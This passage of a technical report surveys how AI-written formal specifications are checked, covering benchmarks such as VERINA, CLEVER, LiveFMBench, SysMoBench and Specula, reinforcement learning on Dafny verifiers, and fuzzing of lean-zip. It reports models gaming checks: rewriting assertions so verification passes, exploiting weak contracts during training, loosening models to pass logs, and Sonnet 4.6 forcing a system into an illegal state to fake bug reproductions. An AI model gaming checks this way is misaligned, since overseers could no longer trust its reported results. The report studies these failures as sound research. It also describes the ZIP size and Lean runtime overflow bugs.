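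The proof rate also calls for caution because in 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never mentions. Biyani and Dvijotham therefore regard "inconclusive" as the right answer for these tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol produced proofs in 32% of its runs on them. These proofs make up about 9% of all its proofs. In these cases, the model probably took the intended behaviour from the existing code or from general knowledge.

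Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 conflicts that arose naturally in GitHub projects between January and September 2026. SpecGuard, again with GPT-5.6 Sol, reported a conflict in nine and proved eight in Lean. It wrongly found no conflict in one and was inconclusive on the other twelve. Because all 22 were real conflicts, this test cannot show how often SpecGuard would raise a false alarm in everyday use.

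## Specifications that say too little

Suppose an arbiter gives the printer to client 1 at every even step and to client 2 at every odd step, without reading their requests. As the previous section noted, this arbiter satisfies the owner's original requirements. But client 2 holds the printer half the time even when it has nothing to print.

The specification lacks a rule that ties grants to requests, such as the one in the section on LTL that stops an old request from justifying a new grant:

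G(g1 → (g1 S r1)), with a matching formula for client 2

The blind arbiter breaks this rule at position 0 unless client 1 happens to be requesting then.

With two clients, an arbiter can still meet all the rules by alternating between them as before but skipping a client that made no request at the current step or the one before. With three clients, the rules become impossible to meet. If all three request the printer at position 0 and immediately withdraw their requests, each must have it at position 0 or 1, so one of those two steps would need a double grant. The author would then have to relax one of the rules, for instance by letting a withdrawal cancel a request.

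The previous section's checks for tautologies, contradictions and unrealizable rules find no fault in the original formulas. Those checks use only the formulas, but the gap is between the formulas and what the owner wanted, so finding it takes some independent evidence of the owner's intent.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification can differ from the intent in two directions. It is sound if it rejects no correct behaviour and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. If C is the set of behaviours the user would accept and S is the set the specification accepts, then:

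- soundness means C ⊆ S
- completeness means S ⊆ C.

The original arbiter rules are incomplete because they accept blind turns. They may also be unsound, because the owner might be happy with an arbiter that drops withdrawn requests, which G(r1 → F g1) rejects. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a specification that accepts everything is sound and one that accepts nothing is complete.

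Nobody has a full list of the behaviours in C, but tests supply a few of them. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, measures both properties of a function's contract using only inputs and their expected outputs:

1. For soundness, the contract must accept every input together with its expected output.
2. For completeness, a tool alters the expected outputs, up to five times per test. The score is the share of altered outputs that the contract rejects.

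This works before anyone has written the function. The tool flips a Boolean, changes a number by up to 10, and drops an element from a list or inserts a random one. Many contracts contain "forall" and can't run as ordinary code, so the Dafny verifier checks whether the contract holds for each pair.

One contract that GPT-4 wrote was for a function that finds the common elements of two lists, a and b. In logical notation, its two postconditions are:

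- for every number x: x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)
- for all positions i < j: result[i] ≠ result[j]

The first line requires every number in the result to be in both lists, and the second forbids repeats. Experts who reviewed the contract had labelled it "strong", the best of three grades. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the right result is [4,5], but the contract accepts others too:

| Result | Contract as written | Contract with ↔ in the first line |
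|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | accepted | accepted |
| [6] | rejected | rejected |
| [4] | accepted | rejected |
| [5] | accepted | rejected |
| [] | accepted | rejected |

The contract scored 0.6 for completeness, and it failed to reject two of the altered outputs, [4] and [5]. In a later article, Lahiri points out that even the empty list passes. A function that always returns an empty list therefore meets the contract, because neither line requires the result to contain any number. Changing the implication (→) to an equivalence (↔) fixes this, since every number in both lists must then be in the result. The second line is still needed to reject [4,4,5].

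Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 contracts in the collection. Its scores mostly agreed with the experts' labels, but it found at least two more contracts labelled "strong" that were too weak. One was for a function that returns the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The contract required only that the result be no smaller than any of the differences, so a billion would satisfy it for most lists. Some of the soundness failures came from errors in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25.

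The completeness score also depends on which wrong outputs the tool tries. For example, a function might need to pick the odd numbers out of a list and keep them in order. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that a method based on altered outputs accepted a contract for this task that did not require the original order. Dropping or inserting a number, as Lahiri's tool does, would not expose the omission, but reordering the list would. Some altered outputs can also be correct. In a task where order doesn't matter, [5,4] is as correct as [4,5], so a contract that rejects [5,4] is unsound but scores higher.

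### Contracts that exclude the inputs

Altered outputs test the postcondition, but a contract's precondition can also be wrong. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, provides separate tests for the two parts. Each task typically has five positive tests and twelve negative ones. The paper uses "sound" and "complete" the opposite way from this report, calling a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs.

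In one task, a function removes the element at index k from a list, counting from 0. The precondition is that k is smaller than the list's length. The postconditions are that the result is one element shorter, that the elements before k stay the same and that the later elements move one place earlier. For the list [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2, the correct result is [1,2,4,5]. The negative tests include [1,2,4], [2,2,4,5] and [1,2,4,4], each of which breaks exactly one postcondition. A contract that leaves out any of the three postconditions therefore accepts one of these wrong results. If a model writes the precondition as "k is smaller than the length minus 1", the positive test with k = 4 shows that the contract excludes a valid input.

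A score based on outputs alone would miss that mistake. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Beyond Type-checking* with a deliberately simple requirement: for any integer x, return any larger integer y. They wrote several contracts and tested each on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. For each input, x + 1 and x + 2 are correct outputs, while x and x − 1 are wrong.

| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
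|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | y > x | all | all | all |
| true | y ≥ x | all | half | all |
| true | y = x + 1 | half | all | all |
| x > 0 | y > x | all | all | one third |
| false | y > x | all | all | none |

The contract in the last row has perfect postcondition scores, but every program satisfies it because no input meets its precondition. The last column, required-input recall, shows the share of required inputs that satisfy the precondition. It can reveal an unusable precondition only if somebody has listed inputs that the program must handle.

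The flaw in the y = x + 1 row is less serious than the score suggests, because that contract rejects some correct programs but accepts no faulty ones. This doesn't hurt a user who wants one working program, whereas a contract with y ≥ x could accept a faulty one.

Nair and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for 350 Lean tasks, the 189 from VERINA and 161 from another benchmark, CLEVER. They used four set-ups with different prompts and repair steps. On the VERINA tasks, 85% to 96% of attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well-formed, which shows only that it had no syntax or type errors.

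The output tests on the VERINA tasks were less informative. In the most successful set-up, 95 of 189 specifications passed every test. Another 11 ran into errors in the evaluation software, 59 gave no clear result, and the software could not handle the remaining 24. GPT-5.6 Sol's specifications therefore passed on at least half of the tasks, but the true share could be much higher. In the set-up modelled on VERINA's own, the evaluation software failed on all 165 specifications it tried and recorded a score of zero. Nair and colleagues could not measure required-input recall on the model's own specifications, so their results don't show how often real contracts exclude inputs they should accept.

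OpenAI's o3, the best model in Ye and colleagues' original test, wrote a correct specification for 52.3% of the VERINA tasks. That figure covers preconditions as well as postconditions, so the two results can't be used to measure how much models have improved.

### Proving equivalence to a reference

A stricter test is to compare the model's specification with one written by a person. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a model an English description of a function and asks for a specification in Lean. The model must then prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It must also write the function and prove that the function meets the reference. The equivalence proof covers every input and output, so it exposes differences that a list of tests can miss. In 2025 the best systems completed every step for one of the 161 tasks.

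This method depends on the reference being right. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER with three AI agents and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's authors reviewed these findings one by one and accepted them all. The agents' own specifications did far better when judged against the English than against the references:

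| Agent | Specification judged a valid reading of the English | Specification proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 41.6% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% |

In these figures, a task counts as a success if any of an agent's runs succeeded. The middle column relies on the agents' own judgement. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's results, but nobody proved that these specifications match the intent, so the figures could be too high.

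Nair and colleagues show how weak a reference can be. CLEVER's task for the area of a triangle with base a and height h has a reference that amounts to:

a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 · result / a = h))

Everything after the first arrow applies only if the base is 0, so for a triangle with base 2 and height 3, the reference accepts any area, including 999. The author probably meant to write (a = 0 → result = 0) ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 · result / a = h), which differs only in its brackets. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly required the result to be a · h / 2 for any non-negative base and height, but no one can prove that equivalent to the faulty reference.

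A good specification can be rejected even when the reference is good, because English often permits several readings. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write all the reasonable readings of 105 tasks on which its second run had not matched the reference. It produced 290 specifications, 15 of which were equivalent to the reference. A proof of equivalence can also hide a shared mistake. Two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent to each other, so a contradictory answer matches a contradictory reference.

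The search for a proof can fail even when two specifications agree. For a task to add x and y, GPT-5.6 Sol's specification required the result to equal x + y, and the reference required result − x − y = 0. The automatic prover that Nair and colleagues used did not prove these equivalent. It found proofs for at most 2.1% of the VERINA tasks in any set-up, a low figure that mostly reflects the prover's limits.

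### Changing the claim to be proved

A model can also pass a check by changing what is checked. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 630 C programs, each with at least one assertion, such as "every element of this array is 0". The model has to add contracts and loop invariants that let the verifier Frama-C prove the assertions. Because the model returns the whole program, it can also alter the code or the assertions.

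Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether each returned program still had the same code and assertions. The table shows the results on the 360 newest programs, averaged over the models. A program counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Models | Attempts per program | Verifier succeeds | Verifier succeeds, code and assertions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reasoning step | 1 | 4.6% | 3.0% |
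| Without a reasoning step | 32 | 21.1% | 13.0% |
| With a reasoning step | 1 | 12.4% | 10.2% |
| With a reasoning step | 32 | 44.8% | 38.2% |

The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, whose score with 32 attempts fell from 23.1% to 2.8%. All the models tested have downloadable weights, and most date from 2025, so today's strongest models may do much better.

In one case, the assertion was that every element a[i] is 0. The model replaced it with the assertion that a[i] is 1 if i shifted right by 16 bits is greater than 250, and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues present this as a weakened assertion. The two versions are equivalent in this program, because i stays below 100,000 and the shifted value is never more than 1. But the model avoided proving that equivalence, which was the difficult part of the task.

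Comparing the code and assertions reliably catches such changes but also flags harmless ones, such as turning a variable into a constant. It can't show whether the original assertion was worth proving. LiveFMBench also doesn't measure whether the new contracts are complete, since a contract that describes very little of a function may be enough for the proof.

### Training a model on weak specifications

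A weak specification does more damage when it is used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A verifier seems ideal for scoring because it is automatic and accepts no invalid proof. Max Tan tried this in a 2026 MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

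Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write code for 618 Dafny programming exercises that came with contracts. An attempt earned 1 point if the verifier accepted it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and nothing otherwise. Attempts that changed the contract or switched off verification also earned nothing. On 265 exercises not used in training, the average reward started at 2.2%, peaked at 58.1% and ended at 53.9%. Because of the partial credit, the peak means that the verifier accepted between 53% and 58% of the programs.

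Tan then read some of the programs. One exercise, about packing cowbells, had a contract with a single postcondition:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model's entire solution was:

```
result := 0;
```

The verifier correctly accepted this, because 0 is not negative. The program doesn't solve the packing problem, but the contract doesn't require it to.

In another exercise, the contract for a farm's remaining area contained a helper function, RemainingFarmArea(a, b), that calculated a · b − a − b + 1. The postcondition required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b), and the model called that function. Tan classes both cases as "specification hacking", but the cowbell program gives users wrong answers, whereas the farm program gives the answer its contract defines. The leaked helper is a problem for training, because the model gets a full reward without working anything out. For the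 same reason, Thakur and colleagues wrote CLEVER's references in a form that Lean can't execute.

These examples don't show how much of the 58.1% came from weak contracts. Tan examined only five of the exercises in detail at each stage of training. The model's programs for those exercises became short and repetitive, which fits the explanation that weak contracts contributed.

To get better training material, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 2,334 Dafny tasks from several sources on how faithful their contracts were, how much of the solution the contracts leaked and how difficult the tasks were. The filter kept 1,149 tasks. It removed 51% of all the tasks and 71% of the tasks from the source used in the first experiment. The grades come from a single model, so the filter probably kept some weak contracts and may have removed some good ones.

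The scores afterwards were much lower:

| Training run | Model | Attempts per task | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered tasks, with error messages | Qwen3-30B | up to 4 | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The filtered tasks were harder by design, came from more sources and required answers in a different format, so the fall from 53.9% to 9.7% doesn't measure how much the model had exploited weak contracts.

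The model also learns less from hard tasks. Tan's training method compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if all attempts succeed or all fail. If each of K attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ. With eight attempts, that is about 94% when p is 30%, but only 8% when p is 1%. Easy contracts, including those that a program can satisfy by returning 0, therefore dominate early training.

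The 9.7% and 31.1% results are not directly comparable either. The last run used a model with about four times as many parameters, a different reward, and up to four attempts per task, with the verifier's error messages provided between attempts. The first two rows show average reward, while the last shows the share of tasks verified within four attempts. The error messages seem to have contributed little directly, since 87 of the 90 verified programs in the validation logs succeeded on the first attempt.

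### SpecRL: a reward for ruling things out

The risk is greater when the model writes the contract itself, because it can write one that is easy to satisfy. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write contracts and loop invariants for existing Dafny programs. If the reward depended only on successful verification, "ensures true" would earn the maximum reward for every program.

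Their main remedy is to add Lahiri's kind of test to the reward. Before training, they ran each program on several inputs, recorded the outputs and had a language model suggest plausible wrong ones. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list, the tests look like this:

| Input | Real output | Altered output | Contract 1 | Contract 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 14 | accepted | rejected |
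| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 100 | accepted | rejected |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 3 | rejected | rejected |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepted | accepted |

Contract 1 requires a non-empty list and guarantees a result no smaller than any number in it. Contract 2 accepts any list, keeps that guarantee and adds that the result must come from the list, unless the list is empty. Both pass verification. The reward is 0.05 for readable output, 0.15 for code that compiles, 0.30 for verification and up to 0.50 for the share of altered outputs the contract rejects. Contract 2 rejects more of them, so it scores 0.875 and contract 1 scores 0.625. The model could still score higher by adding the rule for empty lists that contract 2 lacks.

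If an input fails the precondition, it counts as accepted whatever the output, so contract 1 loses credit for excluding the empty list. A contract with the precondition "false" would reject no altered outputs. As long as the tests include some of the excluded inputs, SpecRL's score therefore penalises the defect that Nair and colleagues' output tests missed.

The graded reward wasn't enough to prevent empty contracts. A contract of "ensures true" would earn 0.50 for passing verification, while a serious contract that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward for trivial annotations such as "ensures true" or "requires false". They also give none if the model changes the program or adds an "assume" statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. A contract like the cowbell one, with "result >= 0", doesn't count as trivial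 and would earn at least 0.50. It would then compete with contracts that reject more than negative numbers.

On 232 longer programs not used for training, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's contracts that passed verification on a single attempt rose from about 5.4% to 10.4%, and its completeness score rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. On the same programs, GPT-5.1 scored 11.1% on verification and 19.6% on completeness. These scores are low, so most of the contracts were still unusable or too weak.

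Both parts of the reward mattered. In a smaller model, removing the altered outputs lowered completeness from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for verification instead raised completeness to 29.4%, but fewer contracts passed verification than before training. A contract can reject many wrong outputs by also rejecting correct ones, and we can detect this only by verifying the contract against the program.

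Huang and colleagues also compared their reward with one that gives full credit to any contract provably at least as strong as a human-written reference. In one example, a program searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference required only that a matching item exist whenever the program returns true, so it rejected just two of eight altered outputs. A model trained with the reference-based reward added a requirement that the program return true if the first item matches. This contract earned full credit but rejected only five altered outputs. SpecRL's contract covered every position in the list and rejected all eight.

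All these scores treat the existing program as correct. If the function for finding the largest number always returned the first number in the list, the recorded outputs would contain the same error. The correct answer for [3,1,4,1,5], 5, would then count as an altered output, and the highest-scoring contract would require the function to return 3.

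## The gap between the specification and the running system

A specification that matches the intent still doesn't help if the proof doesn't apply to the program people run. In the section on fairness, two clients shared a printer lock, and each could check that it was free and take it in a single step. Suppose the real code needs two steps, a read and then a write. Both clients can then read "free" before either writes "taken", and both get the printer. A model checker correctly finds no double grant in the one-step model, but that model doesn't describe the real code.

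A proof about the code itself avoids this problem, but it may cover only part of the program. Even if an engineer proves that the arbiter never makes a double grant, a faulty printer driver can still mix up the two clients' pages.

### Matching a model to recorded runs

Engineers look for a misdescribed system by comparing the model with what the program actually does. In this report's terms, they check conformance. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, set out a method called trace validation:

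1. An engineer adds logging statements to the program. Each one records a step and the new values of variables that also appear in the model.
2. The program runs and produces a finite log.
3. The model checker TLC searches the model for a run that matches the log.

Let S be the set of finite runs the model allows and T the set of runs that fit the log. If the log leaves out some variables, T contains a run for every way of filling in the missing values. The log passes if S ∩ T is not empty.

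In the arbiter's TLA+ specification, "owner" is 0 when the printer is free. A log in which owner goes 0, 1, 0, 2 passes. The log 0, 1, 2 fails if each logged step can match at most one step of the model, because the specification forbids a direct handover between clients by mistake. In this case the code is fine and the model is too strict, but a mismatch alone doesn't show which of them to correct.

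If the log doesn't record the middle value, TLC can fill in 0, which gives 0, 0, 2. It then accepts the log even though the program did what the model forbids. Logging fewer variables takes less work but weakens the check.

Mismatches are common even when experts write the model. Cirstea and colleagues found some in every program they tried. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that trace validation at Microsoft exposed a serious safety bug in a distributed system, and that the team made 107 changes to its main specification in the process. But a passing log is evidence only about the runs it records, and because it is finite, it can't show that a liveness property fails.

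### SysMoBench: modelling the code or reciting the textbook

Language models have read many published TLA+ models of famous protocols, and they can also misdescribe a system by reproducing one of these. In a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, the SysMoBench benchmark team describes asking Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers and uses a protocol called Raft to keep them in agreement. Claude's model passed the syntax check and ran, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, with little specific to Etcd.

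Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built the benchmark to detect this. It contains eleven real systems of between 175 and 5,360 lines of code. Four are small components of the operating system Asterinas, such as locks. Four are distributed systems, including Etcd's version of Raft and the leader election in ZooKeeper, and a compiler generated the other three. The AI gets the source code and writes a TLA+ model, which goes through four phases:

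| Phase | Question | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Does the model parse? | The whole model, with part marks for individual actions |
| Execution | Can TLC run it? | Share of the model's actions that run without errors |
| Conformance | Does it match recorded runs of the real system? | Agreement with the logs, action by action |
| Invariants | Does it obey rules that experts wrote for this system? | Share of the rules that hold |

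According to the SIGOPS article, leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants.

For the conformance phase, the benchmark cuts each log into windows. A window consists of the state before a step, the action, and the state after it. One of Claude Sonnet's mistakes in modelling ZooKeeper shows how the check works. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and each server stores only the latest vote from every other server. Sonnet's model kept all of them. Suppose server A has a vote from server B and then receives a new one:

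| State | Votes from B that A stores |
|---|---|
| Before, in the log | B votes for B in round 1 |
| After, in the log | B votes for C in round 2 |
| After, in Sonnet's model | B votes for B in round 1; B votes for C in round 2 |

TLC starts the model in the logged "before" state, applies the action "A receives a vote from B", and checks whether the model can reach the logged "after" state. The model never discards a vote, so it can't reach that state and the window fails. If the model then checks for a majority by counting stored votes, it may count B twice and elect a leader that the real system would not.

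The same model was also too strict. It let a server handle a message only if the message's round number was no higher than the server's own. When the message's number is higher, ZooKeeper's code raises the server's number to match and then handles the message. It is ordinary in every election for a server in round 1 to receive a message from round 2, but Sonnet's model had no step for this.

Because TLC tests each window separately, the result shows which action is wrong. It doesn't cover code that didn't run while the log was recording. In one test of an Asterinas lock, an action had no windows because nothing had called it.

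### How much the scores mean

Passing the syntax, execution and invariant phases is weak evidence that a specification matches the running system. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) had four Claude models describe a lock, the simplest system in the benchmark, in JavaScript instead of TLA+. All four descriptions passed those three phases. But Claude Haiku 4.5's description rejected every action, so it never left its initial state and, like the arbiter that does nothing, broke no rule. Only the conformance phase exposed the problem. The description matched 6 of 28 windows, and nothing was supposed to change in any of those 6.

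Conformance scores also need careful interpretation. In the same test, the description by Claude Fable 5 matched none of the 11 windows in which a thread releases the lock. Dubray calls this a modelling defect, but also notes that the release works when the description runs from its initial state. Fable had added a variable for what each thread was doing. The logs did not contain it, so the replay started each window without the value the release needed. Fable's score of 50% is therefore partly due to a mismatch between the description and the replay. On Etcd's version of Raft, which is much harder, none of 20 attempts by the four models passed every phase, while a handwritten description matched all 97 windows.

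In the review *SysMoBench*, muratbuffalo asks more generally whether the conformance score penalises good abstraction, since a useful model leaves out irrelevant detail and a line-by-line translation of the code may match the logs better. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model coarser than the logs can fail. This may explain some lost points, but not Sonnet's mistakes with ZooKeeper, where it got the votes themselves wrong.

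The help in the prompts, by contrast, raises the scores. The prompt for Etcd lists six groups of behaviour to model and five to leave out. A reviewer at emptysqua.re who writes TLA+ models says they probably couldn't write instructions this good without having already written the model. Choosing what to leave out is a large part of modelling, and here people had already done it.

The 46% and 41% are also no longer the latest figures. In SysMoBench's April 2026 leaderboard data, the eleven plain language models average about 70% on conformance and 62% on invariants. But these scores include specifications that an AI agent repaired. According to SysMoBench's *Usage* guide, the agent makes limited edits when a specification fails the syntax or execution phase, so that the later phases can still test it. Much of the increase is probably due to specifications that TLC could not run before the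 repair.

The table also includes results from July 2026. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) measured these in the same way on five other systems, including the database MongoDB. Their paper, *Specula*, describes a system of AI agents that writes and checks TLA+ models.

| Test | AI system | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SysMoBench's eleven systems, after repair | GPT-5.4 | 88% | 65% |
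| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 79% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 81% |
| | Specula with Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Five other systems | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 70% | 84% |
| | The same, with the official TLA+ tools | 75% | 82% |
| | Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |
| | Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 90% |
| | Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 17% |

Giving Claude Code the official TLA+ tools hardly changed its scores. Specula's procedure, which repeatedly sends the agents back to the real code, raised scores more, but the results for Haiku show that it is of little use to a weak model.

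### How Specula keeps a model honest

Specula's agents read the code, its comments and its bug reports, then write a model and the invariants it should satisfy. They add logging statements to the code and run trace validation. If a log fails validation, they repair the model.

An agent that only has to make logs pass can do so by loosening the model. For example, a model of the arbiter in which g1 and g2 may change in any way at any step accepts every possible log, but it also allows double grants, which the real arbiter never makes. In a model of Kudu, a data storage system, an agent's repair let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. All the recorded runs then passed. The real server overwrites entries only if they conflict with the new ones. In the loosened model, a delayed message could delete an entry that the servers had already agreed on.

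Specula catches this by model-checking every repaired model against the invariants, which can expose a model that is too loose. Recorded runs are the check for models that are too strict. A broken invariant may also be caused by a real bug or by a mistake in the invariant itself. MongoDB, for instance, can be configured to treat an entry as committed once most servers have it in memory, before any of them has written it to disk. The textbook rule for Raft requires committed entries to be on disk, so checking that rule would report the developers' deliberate choice as a bug. Specula found the change in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant.

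Specula takes the trace that breaks the invariant and tries to make the actual program follow it, to separate real bugs from faults in the model. Cheng, Su and colleagues applied Specula to 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 200 of them by model checking. One was a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler for at least five years. They had reported 89 of the bugs, and developers had confirmed 68. On the five systems in the table, Specula found 62 bugs and Claude Code alone found two. A run typically cost $57 and took under four hours.

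Reproducing a bug is strong evidence that it is real, provided the agent follows the rules. Thirty-nine false bugs reached the reproduction step with Sonnet 4.6. The agent rejected 33 after failing to reproduce them, but for the other six it forced the running system into an illegal state to make the reproduction succeed. Opus 4.8 did not do this.

The absence of further bugs is much weaker evidence. A perfect conformance score means the model accepts the recorded runs, not every run of the code. More than 99% of the invariants were safety properties, so very few could have been like the arbiter's response rule. Cheng, Su and colleagues state that Specula gives no formal guarantee, because its agents may leave something out of the model or miss an invariant.

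### A restaurant's payment system

The recorded runs can also be misleading. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) audited the payment software that Claude models had written for Dubray's own restaurant. The software has to keep the register in agreement with a card terminal and with Finix, the payment processor. The register can't communicate with the terminal directly and instead polls Finix every two seconds.

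Claude agents built a TLA+ model in which every action cites the lines of code it describes. With the failures that the code was designed to handle, such as lost messages, TLC found no violation in any reachable state. The model then allowed five further events, one at a time, and each led to a violation. Together with problems found while building and testing the model, this gave seven gaps. In the most serious one, nothing has to break:

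1. The register asks Finix to create a charge.
2. Before Finix has created it, a member of staff cancels the sale. There is nothing to cancel yet, so the register marks the sale as cancelled.
3. Finix creates the charge, and the customer taps a card on the terminal.
4. Finix takes the money. The register still shows a cancelled sale and has no record that would lead anyone to the charge.

Dubray reproduced this on the unmodified code. In two other test runs, the register recorded a payment of $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid.

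All these runs used an emulator, a program in the same project that imitates Finix. The part of the model that describes the register's state changes matched all 101 recorded windows, but the emulator had supplied Finix's side of every one. Dubray then sent test requests to Finix's test service. If the register accidentally requests the same charge twice, Finix returns an error that identifies the existing charge. The code looked for the charge's identifier in a field that the emulator included in its reply but the real service does not. The code for recovering from duplicate requests therefore worked in every test with the emulator but could never run against the real service.

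Further trace validation against the emulator could not have found this mistake, because the code and the emulator shared a misunderstanding. Dubray calls this a correlated oracle, where an oracle is whatever decides if a result is correct. Claude models both wrote and audited the software, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The audit did find faults in the author's own work, but correcting the mistake about the reply required checking against the real service.

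The model was still useful for the repair. Claude agents wrote a patch based on the rule that the software must leave a record of any charge it abandons that might still go through. TLC confirmed that the original violations were gone, but found that the patch could record a partial payment before rejecting it, which a second patch corrected. An early draft also refunded partial payments automatically. Dubray removed this because it would have let every employee issue refunds, a concern that was not in the code or the model.

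### lean-zip and its round-trip theorem

A proof about the program itself needs no separate model that could drift from the code. In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project, pointed out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that nobody was formally verifying large AI-written programs, such as a C compiler that Anthropic's agents had built in two weeks. AI agents have written both the code and the proofs for a smaller program, lean-zip, which is a Lean version of the widely used C compression library zlib.

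One of its main theorems concerns a round trip. If you compress any data of less than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. For data d and compression level k:

size(d) < 2³⁰ → decompress(compress(d, k)) = d

A later version, in Lean's slides from June 2026, replaces the fixed limit with one that the caller chooses.

The theorem covers every input below the limit, but it is incomplete in the sense of the previous section. "Compress" and "decompress" functions that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it without saving any space. The theorem also does not require other programs to be able to read the compressed data. If both functions implemented the zlib format incorrectly in the same way, the round trip would still succeed, just as the payment code matched its emulator. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression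 format and passed zlib's test suite, so these are limits of the theorem rather than known faults in the program.

The theorem covers decompression only for data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. This is the most important omission for security, because an attacker would send other data. The theorem also sets no limit on time or memory.

### 105 million attempts to break it

In April 2026, the programmer kirancodes used a Claude agent to fuzz lean-zip, running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). kirancodes first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up early if it saw that the code had been verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times.

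Fuzzing found no memory fault, such as reading or writing outside an array, in the application code of the Lean version of zlib. zlib's home page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists recent fixes for two such faults in the C version, one of which could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. But Lean's design probably explains much of the Lean version's result, because it rules out most memory faults whether or not anyone proves a theorem about the program. The fuzzers also looked mainly for crashes, not for incorrect output, so the result provides little evidence that decompressing compressed data returns the original.

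They did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. The first was in the unverified code that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file itself. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this for a denial-of-service attack on a service that opens uploaded archives.

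The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as allocating memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because it needs 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit computer stores such numbers only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and starts again from 0 after that. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

The runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program then tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The resulting buffer overflow overwrites whatever comes next in memory. When kirancodes published the results, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

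A crafted ZIP file could trigger the overflow through the same unchecked size, so the unproved archive code gave an attacker a way to reach a bug in the runtime beneath the proved code. Comparing the stated size with the real one would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime.

### The trusted base

Everything that a proof assumes to be correct without proving it is called the trusted base. For a compiled Lean program it includes these parts:

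- the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks every step of a proof
- Lean's compiler, which turns the program into C, and the C compiler that turns this into machine code
- the runtime
- the operating system and the hardware.

The kernel is the best protected of these. Lean's slides list several independent kernels, written by different people in different languages, and a bug in one is likely to make it disagree with the others. Having several kernels would not have helped with the buffer overflow, because they check proofs and don't run the program.

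Earlier studies of verified software found bugs in similar places. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. One was CompCert, much of which has a machine-checked proof. As kirancodes recalls, the team found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs:

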